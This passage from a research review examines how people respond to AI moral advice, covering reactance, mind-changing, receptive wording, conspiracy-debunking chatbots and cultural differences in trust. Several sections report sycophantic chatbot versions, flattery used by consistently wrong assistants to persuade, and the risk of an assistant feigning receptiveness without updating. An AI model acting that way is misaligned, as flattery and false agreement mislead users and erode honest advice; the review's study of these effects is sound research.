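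Expressing agreement is also weak evidence of interest in the other side, since participants may just have copied the chatbot's manners. Their comments about their discussion partner are more informative. Among participants with a good impression of their partner, 68% of the opposing group praised the partner's reasoning, while 67% of the balanced group and 53% of the reinforcing group mentioned personality, such as being friendly or understanding. Being contradicted may have drawn people's attention to arguments, but each percentage represents only 9 to 13 people.

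### Challenging people without ordering them about

People often become irritated when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose, and may reassert it by doing the opposite of what they are told. Psychologists call this reactance. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) studied how a chatbot can challenge someone without provoking reactance.

Their 158 American participants imagined going back on a good resolution, for example by planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, or a flight after deciding to cut their emissions. They told a chatbot based on GPT-4o their plan, and it tried to correct them in one of three styles. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third version, which the researchers call "verbal leakage", seemed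 to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself, for instance by starting to call a new television "less necessary" before suggesting cheaper options.

| Response to the message | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Felt threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1–7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Caught attention and prompted thought (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
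| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Verbal leakage surprised people more than politeness did, and some participants found it funny or compared it to a "sarcastic friend". But it made people about as angry as a direct order did, and they felt it threatened their freedom about as much. The three styles did not differ reliably in how much they caught people's attention or made them stop and think, although the comments suggest that verbal leakage was more engaging. Politeness was the most persuasive style, although many participants called it bland or generic. The direct style sometimes backfired. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the chatbot was right.

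All the average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale, so even the direct style caused only mild anger. However, participants were imagining the situation, received a single challenge and could not argue back. In the scenarios, they had also already accepted the recommendation that the chatbot was defending. People might resist much more strongly when an assistant disputes something they really believe, such as their view of assisted dying.

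### What a change of mind does to a reputation

People lose standing with others when they give up a moral position. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies, with 5,552 participants in total, of leaders who changed their minds. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes a typical study, in which nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage and later reversed it. In some versions the politician had first defended the position on moral grounds ("it's a matter of justice"), and in others on practical grounds, such as the cost of changing the system.

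Participants found politicians who had first justified their position on moral grounds more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support, and no more courageous. Even participants who agreed with the new position thought these politicians hypocritical, though slightly less so. The effect was modest, and it did not appear in every one of the 15 studies. When a leader in one study attributed the change to a transformative event, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, participants thought the leader braver but still hypocritical.

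Kreps and her co-authors attribute the penalty to people hearing a moral stance as a commitment, which a leader should not break. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance look inspiring and persuasive at first, but end up looking worse if they change their minds. People also seem to prefer absolute commitments to qualified ones. *When hypocrisy is rewarded* (2021) reports that someone who says lying is never acceptable, and then lies, earns more trust and political support than someone who says lying is sometimes acceptable and acts accordingly.

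These findings seem to suggest that an assistant should state firm moral views and never retreat from them. But Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that such studies leave out details that people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. This objection is especially relevant to conversations, because a user who has just made a good argument knows exactly what the assistant is responding to, while voters rarely see what changed a politician's mind. An article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, advises people who contradict themselves to describe the arguments that convinced them, or to present themselves as open to rational argument. With either approach, the contradiction is less surprising and seems less hypocritical, and an assistant could easily use both.

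It is also unclear whether people think a chatbot can make a moral commitment. If they don't, they may see its change of position as neither hypocritical nor courageous.

The closest evidence on chatbots concerns factual mistakes. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the mistake. All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, 4.79 when the expert chatbot corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did.

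Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility. Their experiment shows only that it did less damage than correction by someone else, because there was no group in which Drew made no mistake and none in which the mistake went uncorrected. Drew also brought up the mistake without the user having argued against it. And a mistake about spinach is easy to forgive, since anyone can pick up wrong information, but someone who reverses a moral judgment may seem not to have meant the original one.

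Users may not notice when a chatbot changes its position, and so may not credit or fault it for conceding. In their experiment on self-driving cars, Sun and Wang asked participants how far the chatbot's opinions had seemed to shift to match their own. The average was 4.58 out of 7 for the versions that moved to the participant's side and 4.01 for the versions that kept presenting both sides. The gap is small, given that one set of instructions told the chatbot to argue only for the user's view.

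### Wording that shows receptiveness

How people phrase their disagreement also affects whether others want to keep talking to them. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, studied language that communicates a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views, and developed an algorithm that recognises it. They had government executives discuss contentious policies. People considered executives better teammates and advisors when the algorithm and their discussion partners rated them as more receptive. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict these judgments, so people seem to be poor judges of how open they sound. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

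Yeomans and colleagues then turned the algorithm into a "recipe" for writers. Those who followed it seemed more desirable as future collaborators, and their messages seemed more persuasive. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, a later set of studies with 17,184 participants, found that training one person in the technique also made a political opponent use more of it. The opponents copied phrases and also adopted other features of the style, which the researchers take as a sign of deeper engagement. This is better evidence of continued reasoning than a stated wish to return, because it comes from what people wrote in reply.

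In the updated algorithm, expressions of agreement and acknowledgement, such as "I see your point about…", have coefficients of about 0.26, while hedges such as "perhaps" have one of about 0.04. Negations such as "can't" lower the receptiveness score (−0.07), and words that introduce reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", barely change it (−0.004). So a reply can sound receptive while giving few reasons and conceding nothing.

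An assistant could use this technique to tell a user that her worry about pressure from relatives is serious and still explain why it favours assisted dying, which might cause less resistance than flatly contradicting her. The risk is that an assistant could write "I see your point" every time without letting any point affect its view. In all these studies, people talked to other people, and they may have taken such phrases as a sign of effort. Users who have seen the same phrase in hundreds of chatbot replies may give it less weight.

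### Arguing with specific reasons

People will stay in a conversation with an AI that tells them they are wrong, at least about matters of fact. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the AI argued against that evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers repeated the experiment and removed possible causes of the effect one at a time.

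In the first of two new studies, 1,290 Americans rated their confidence in their theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
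| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. The groups were too small to rule out modest differences among the other versions, but neither a neutral appearance nor a friendly format seems to have been essential.

In the second study, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and by 1.4 points in a group that talked to the AI about something unrelated. A single message tailored to the participant's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that this message had 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%), so being able to argue back may add something but accounts for little of the change.

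Across this study and the two from 2024, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further drop in belief of about 2 points. But the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

Few participants left early. In the first study, 2.9% left before giving their final rating, with no reliable difference between the versions, including the debate. In the second, 5.1% of those assigned to discuss their theory left, compared with 2.4% of those assigned to discuss something unrelated, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the researchers paid participants to finish, these low rates show that people tolerated the disagreement, but not that they wanted more of it.

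The number of optional messages people send is a better measure of how much they want to keep talking. Hewitt and colleagues required participants to send an LLM at least two messages and allowed up to ten. Those who discussed policy sent an average of 6.6 over about ten minutes, and 72% of participants found the conversation enjoyable. But nobody had told the models to disagree, so many of the conversations may have been friendly.

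Reasons probably mattered more here than in Landes and colleagues' laptop dilemma because someone committed to a conspiracy theory may never have seen the evidence against it. Only some moral disagreements depend on factual beliefs in this way. Someone who opposes assisted dying because she expects doctors to overlook coercion may respond to evidence about how often that happens, but someone who thinks killing is always wrong isn't relying on a factual belief that the AI could correct.

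Changing a user's mind is also weak evidence that the AI had the better argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), LLMs argued for assigned answers to questions about subjects such as physics and probability. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ reliably. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. Users who argue with an assistant about morality usually don't get such feedback either.

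### Conceding only to good arguments

Few studies have directly tested an AI that yields to good arguments, and none appears to have compared it with both an AI that never changes its position and one that always yields. Naveed and Fain came closest. They instructed their accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini to keep its position when challenged unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason. They instructed their strongly sycophantic version to move towards the user's view.

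The accuracy-first version was rated lower, but its manner differed too, so the ratings don't show that people dislike an AI that yields only to good arguments. Participants also came up with their own objections, so some may never have given it a good reason to change its view and would have seen it as stubborn.

Naveed and Fain's second study suggests that people may work harder on a draft when the feedback is critical. In it, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. They expanded their drafts more with the accuracy-first version than with the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ reliably.

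A decisive experiment would control both the quality of the objection and the chatbot's response. Suppose a chatbot says that the laptop's owner should keep his promise to his uncle. Participants would put one of two objections to it. A good one is that the uncle has since bought another laptop and no longer wants this one, and a poor one is that everybody breaks promises. The chatbot would then either concede or hold its position, in equally respectful language. Let *T*(*q*, *r*) be average trust after an objection of quality *q* (*g* for good, *p* for poor) and a response *r* (*c* for conceding, *h* for holding). The important quantity is

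*D* = [*T*(*g*, *c*) − *T*(*g*, *h*)] − [*T*(*p*, *c*) − *T*(*p*, *h*)].

If people just like winning the argument, conceding will raise trust by about the same amount whether the objection is good or poor, and *D* will be near zero. If conceding raises trust by half a point after the good objection and lowers it by half a point after the poor one, *D* is 1, and people are rewarding the chatbot for responding to reasons.

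A single exchange can't show whether a chatbot always yields or was persuaded this time, so participants would then raise the other objection as well. For some participants, the chatbot would concede both times, for some it would never concede, and for some it would concede only to the good objection. Half of the participants should also argue against their own opinion. A concession would then move the chatbot away from what they believe, so any gain in their trust could not come from liking that it agreed with them.

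After the required exchanges, the researchers would let participants stop or continue, and count the extra messages. They would also offer each participant a link to the best case for the side they reject, and record who opened it. A week later, they would record who came back to discuss a new dilemma, and ask everyone to explain the opposing argument well enough to satisfy someone who accepts it. A chatbot that always concedes might get the most return visits while its users open the link least often. A questionnaire about trust alone would not detect this pattern.

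## Differences between individuals and between cultures

The averages in these experiments may hide opposite reactions to the same advice. If half of a group trusts a chatbot more than a human and the other half trusts it less, the average shows no difference. Researchers therefore look for traits, such as age, politics or religion, that predict how a person will react.

### Two ways a trait can matter

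A trait can make someone more trusting in general, or it can change how they react to one feature of the advice, such as its source label. Suppose that participants read the advice to keep the promise to the uncle, labelled as either an AI's or a human's, and rate their trust in the adviser. Let *L* be 1 for the AI label and 0 for the human label, and let *Z* be the participant's score on some trait. A common model of their trust is

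*T* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*L* + *b*₂*Z* + *b*₃*LZ*.

Here *b*₂ is the change in trust in a human adviser for each additional point on the trait, and *b*₃ is the extra change when the adviser is an AI. The label affects everyone equally, however trusting they are, only if *b*₃ is zero. The same model works for flattery if *L* stands for a flattering reply instead of an AI label.

Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more gave up more of their belief in a conspiracy theory after an AI argued against it. These participants may be easier to persuade in general. The studies can't rule this out because nobody in them heard the same arguments from a person.

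The coefficient *b*₃, which statisticians call an interaction, is hard to estimate. When half the participants have a trait and half don't, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the label's average effect. So researchers need four times as many participants to measure the interaction equally precisely, and sixteen times as many to detect one half as large as the label's effect. An experiment just large enough to detect an effect of the label will therefore miss most differences between kinds of people. Cheng and colleagues report that adjusting for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI barely changed sycophancy's average effect, but random assignment makes that likely even if some people are much more susceptible than others.

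### Age, education and experience with AI

Aharoni and colleagues tested whether age, education, political ideology or recent experience with language models predicted how well participants could identify GPT-4's passages. None was a statistically significant predictor, with *p* values from 0.07 for ideology to 0.75 for experience. In a sample of 286, a correlation of about 0.12 would have been significant, so strong links are unlikely. However, the researchers tested these traits only against participants' accuracy, so the results don't show whether they predict how much people believe a machine's writing.

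Participants' general attitudes also differed from their reactions to the passages. They had just preferred GPT-4's moral passages to the students' without knowing who wrote them, but they rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at 2.38 out of 5, and the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62.

The evidence on age is clearer for tasks without a moral element. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, the likelihood that people relied on an AI's advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age. If that rate is steady, a 65-year-old would be about 14 points less likely to rely on it than a 25-year-old. Gender made no difference. People's confidence in their first decision mattered more, and they were 0.49 percentage points less likely to change it for each extra point of confidence on a 100-point scale. Tamura and colleagues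 also found that people who had felt less sure of their judgment of the switch dilemma were more likely to reverse it. Confidence in a particular answer may therefore be a better predictor of whether someone follows an AI's advice than their age or gender.

The link between age and trust varies by country. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes a survey in 17 countries in which younger people generally trusted AI more, but older people trusted it more in China and South Korea. People with a university education or a managerial job also tended to trust it more.

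Experience with chatbots may help people catch their mistakes. When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was wrong, participants who knew more about chatbots answered more accurately. Participants' existing trust in chatbots also influenced whether they checked its answers. But these were factual questions, and knowing that chatbots make things up is less useful when people can't look up the answer. Training in ethics might be more relevant to moral advice, but Meincke and colleagues' expert panel was too small to show whether such training matters.

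### Politics and agreement with the verdict

People's politics seem to affect how they judge an AI's moral verdict mainly through the verdict's content. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 804 people. Participants read about an AI system that had detected an unusual pattern in someone's decisions that might be a sign of prejudice. One alert, which suits liberal intuitions, concerned a loan manager who had rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples. Another, which suits conservative intuitions, concerned a judge who had sided unusually often with claims against corporations over pollution.

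Participants said how much they trusted the AI's judgment, whether it was being fair, and whether the person should be investigated, and completed a questionnaire about AI in general. People with a better opinion of AI judged its verdicts more favourably. Whether a verdict agreed with the participant's politics also affected these judgments, even after the researchers controlled for general attitudes to AI. In the model above, opinion of AI shifted trust overall, while politics changed how the AI's finding affected trust.

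Liu and Moore take this to suggest that AI could not easily mediate moral disputes, because each side would accept the AI's verdict only when it agreed with them. They connect the effect to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. A more charitable explanation is that someone who already believes banks discriminate against same-sex couples has reason to find an alert about it more plausible, just as a doctor takes a positive test result more seriously when the patient has symptoms. The experiments show that people's beliefs affect their trust in an AI's verdict, but they don't establish that this is irrational.

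The researchers also expected the effect to be stronger among conservatives. Their first two experiments were a weak test of this, because only about 100 of the 502 participants were right of centre. The AI was also a pattern-detection system that gave no moral argument, so people might react differently to a chatbot that explained its verdict.

### Religion and robot preachers

Religious people do not seem to distrust AI in general. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* found that students in Poland and the United Kingdom who practised their religion more often trusted AI more. In the Malaysian survey by Liew and colleagues, religiosity was not reliably linked to respondents' views of how moral chatbots are (*p* = 0.056). However, people may be willing to use AI without accepting it as a religious authority.

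In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) tested how robot preachers affect religious commitment in places of worship. Their starting theory was that people prefer to learn from those who act in ways that would be against their own interests if they didn't believe what they said. The usual example is someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe and then eats it. A priest's celibacy gives the congregation similar evidence of sincerity. A robot can recite the same sermon, but it makes no such sacrifice, and most listeners don't think it has any faith.

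The table shows the results of the three studies. The gap in credibility is how much less credible participants found the machine than a human, in standard deviations. The figures for Singapore and the online study are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Setting | Participants | Gap in credibility | Commitment after the machine's sermon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist temple in Kyoto | 398 | 0.45 | 68% donated to the temple, compared with 80% after a human's sermon |
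| Taoist temple in Singapore | 239 | About 1.4 | Donations about 27% lower |
| Online, American Christians | 274 | About 1.3 | 5.41 out of 10, compared with 6.41 |

The machine in Kyoto was Mindar, a robot built to resemble the Buddhist deity of mercy. Visitors chose which preacher to hear, and the sermons differed. Those who heard Mindar were also less likely to believe in God (39% versus 62%), but the difference in donations remained after the researchers controlled for religious belief and earlier donations.

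The Singapore study was an experiment in which a robot and a human gave the same sermon, taken from the Tao Te Ching. But the researchers randomly assigned days, rather than individual visitors, to each preacher, and the study lasted only two weeks. Their analysis treats every visitor as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

In the online study, participants all read the same sermon, written by one of the researchers, but some were told that it came from an AI program and others that it came from a preacher. They rated the supposed AI 3.28 out of 10 for having a mind and the supposed preacher 8.57. This difference statistically accounted for the gap in credibility, which is less surprising given that one of the credibility questions was whether the author believed the message, and believing something requires a mind.

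The Kyoto study also found a difference between individuals. Among visitors who considered human preachers highly credible, the odds of donating after hearing Mindar were 0.23 times the odds after hearing a human. Among those who thought less of human preachers, the odds were about the same after either preacher (a ratio of 0.95). People who already respected the clergy therefore seem to have reacted most strongly to the robot. However, visitors rated the credibility of human preachers after the sermon, so the sermon may have influenced their ratings.

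These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which people followed an AI's moral advice about as much as a human's. One explanation is that readers can judge the advice about the laptop without knowing anything about its author. A sermon on a familiar scripture contains few new arguments, so its effect may depend more on whether the preacher lives by it. The studies also measured different things. Donations go to the temple, and visitors in Singapore found the temple itself less credible when it used a robot. The measure closest to following advice was these visitors' willingness to share the sermon's message, where the difference was small and barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

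### Where the experiments took place

Most of the best-known experiments on AI moral advice used American or British participants. Krügel and colleagues, Dillion and colleagues, and Aharoni and colleagues all recruited in the United States, while Myers and Everett recruited in the United Kingdom, as did Landes and colleagues for their first study. Exceptions include Tamura and colleagues' experiment in Japan and Zhang and Zhao's in China, but these used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others.

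The cases are also a problem because they, like the participants, come from particular cultures. The conventional transgressions in Aharoni and colleagues' study included eating with one's fingers in a restaurant and a man wearing a skirt to the office. In much of India, eating with one's fingers breaks no convention. A reader there might find both GPT-4's explanation and the student's strange, and the ratings would then be weak evidence of how that reader sees AI.

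Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the human advice they compared with chatbots' replies, which came from Reddit users and professional columnists, probably also reflects American norms. In other cultures, a reply that seems sycophantic by that standard might be ordinary tact, and advice to put oneself before one's parents might seem selfish instead of supportive.

### Fear of AI judges in 20 countries

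*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of how people in different countries see AI in morally important roles. The researchers surveyed 500 people in each country, matched to the population in age and gender. The countries included China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and South Africa as well as Western ones. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

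Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53). To check whether these differences were due to chance, the researchers built 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. For every occupation, fear varied more between the real countries (a variance of at least 13.2) than between the artificial ones (at most 4.2).

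AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries. This is more reliable than the ranking of countries, because people in different places may use rating scales differently. Suppose that someone's answer is

rating = *a* + *k* × fear,

where *a* and *k* depend on their country's habits in answering surveys and *k* is positive. A high average in India could reflect real fear or a habit of choosing high numbers. But within India, *a* and *k* are the same for every occupation and cannot change their order.

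Dong and colleagues tried to explain the fears by asking which of eight traits, such as fairness, warmth and sincerity, each job required, and how far AI "at its full potential" could have them. They counted how many of the eight requirements each participant thought AI could meet. Each additional requirement met went with only about one point less fear. The count explained just 0.4% of the variation between individual ratings, but 40% of the variation between country averages. Averaging removes most of the individual differences that make single ratings hard to predict. Part of the 40% also came from general differences between occupations, and allowing for these reduced the figure to about 15%.

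This account underestimated how much people feared AI judges, so some of that fear must have another cause. People may object to a machine having the authority to punish them, whatever its character. If so, the results may not apply to a chatbot whose advice they can ignore. The participants were also thinking of AI in general. Before rating it, they watched a short video with examples such as self-driving cars, Siri and online advertisements.

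When the researchers controlled for AI's perceived traits, people feared AI religious workers about as much as AI journalists. AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17 countries. People may therefore find a robot preacher unconvincing without fearing it.

### Openness to chatbots in East Asia

People often explain differences in attitudes to AI by contrasting individualist with collectivist cultures. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, a study of Swiss students, suggests that empathic understanding might matter more in collectivist cultures and calls for research to test this. The 20-country survey gives this kind of explanation little support. Fear of AI did not correlate significantly with individualism, religiosity, national income or several other measures in any of the six occupations. With only 20 countries,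 though, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed moderate links.

People in some cultures may be more ready to see human qualities in machines. *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (Folk, Wu and Heine, 2025) reports two studies with 1,659 people. In the first, 675 university students imagined talking to a chatbot or a person. Compared with students from a European background, those from an East Asian background expected to enjoy the chatbot more relative to the person, and were more approving of someone else forming a social bond with a chatbot. The tendency to attribute human qualities to technology statistically accounted for differences like these.

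*How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* similarly found that Chinese participants saw a service robot as more human-like and warmer than Americans did, but not as more competent. Familiarity may also contribute to cultural differences, but according to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, exposure to social chatbots did not fully account for those that Folk and colleagues found. PsyPost adds that the participants responded to hypothetical situations, so they might act differently with a real chatbot.

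The credibility gap between robot and human preachers was smallest in Kyoto, but Taoists in Singapore and Christians in the United States reacted almost equally strongly. The results therefore don't show a simple pattern of robot preachers doing better in East and Southeast Asia than in the United States, which would be expected if seeing a mind in a machine made people accept its moral authority. The Kyoto figure is also hard to compare with the others because visitors there rated both the robot and the human after hearing only one of them. Jackson told ZME Science that the team could make no claims about cultures other than the three it had studied.

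### Why general trust in AI is a poor guide

Surveys of attitudes to AI cover many more countries than experiments do. In a Pew Research Centre survey of 25 countries, reported by IT-Online, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. In the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, about half were more concerned than excited. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third named AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

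None of these questions is about moral advice. A person who worries about jobs or surveillance may still find a chatbot's answer about a broken promise convincing, while an enthusiast for AI in medicine may think it absurd to ask a machine about right and wrong. Even questionnaires about trust tend to leave morality out. The scale given to the Polish and British students measured reliability, functionality and usefulness, which are close to what Mayer and colleagues call ability. It did not measure benevolence or integrity.

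A country can seem favorable to AI on one measure and wary of it on another. The 17-country survey found relatively high trust in AI in India, but Dong and colleagues found that India was among the countries most afraid of AI in the six occupations. Indians may welcome AI as a tool but fear it as a judge or a doctor. They may also tend to choose high numbers on both questions, which would make them look both trusting and afraid. Japan was among the least afraid of the 20 countries, but visitors to the temple in Kyoto found Mindar less credible than a human priest.

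A simple calculation shows how little a general survey might reveal. Suppose that general trust in AI and trust in its moral judgment both follow a bell curve across countries, with a correlation of *r* between them. The probability that the more trusting of two countries on the first measure is also the more trusting on the second is

P = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

If *r* is 0.3, this is about 60%, not much better than chance, and even if *r* is 0.7, it is only about 75%. We can't determine the true correlation from these surveys, but the evidence from individuals gives no reason to expect a high one. General trust in AI did not reliably predict how moral Liew and colleagues' respondents thought chatbots were, or who changed their minds in Tamura and colleagues' experiment.

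Research on blame comes closer to moral judgment. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared the United States, Japan and Germany and found people surprisingly willing to hold AI systems morally responsible. But blaming an AI for what it did is different from believing what it says about right and wrong, and someone who thinks an AI can be guilty may even be more wary of its advice.

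### Separating the reader from the reply

The best way to compare countries is to have people in each judge the same moral verdict from an AI, but keeping the verdict the same is difficult. If Japanese and American participants ask a chatbot about the laptop in their own languages, they may get different advice. A model that has learned mostly from English text may also give advice that reflects English-speaking cultures. If people in Japan trusted it less than Americans did, they might be rejecting its values rather than the idea of moral advice from a machine.

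Researchers can avoid this by translating a single reply, but the reply may then sound natural in one language and blunt or overly formal in the other. Questionnaires have the same problem. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, a study with only Chinese participants, warns that words for moral emotions may not mean the same thing in different languages. Dong and colleagues had their materials translated into each language and back to catch such differences. Back-translation catches errors of meaning more easily than differences in tone.

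A better solution is to show people in each country the same translated advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. An awkward translation or an unpopular verdict should lower the ratings under both labels, so the gap between them would show how people react to the source. If the gap is one point in the United States and half a point in Japan, the source matters less to the Japanese participants, even if they like the advice less overall. The supposed human would need to have similar standing in both countries, such as a local ethics teacher.

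Even then, the word "AI" might make Japanese participants think of a foreign company's product and Americans think of a domestic one. Researchers could test this by naming a domestic developer for some participants and a foreign one for others. They should also repeat the experiment with advice that people in each country wrote for their own culture, because the same chatbot answer about family obligations may be believable in one country but not in another.
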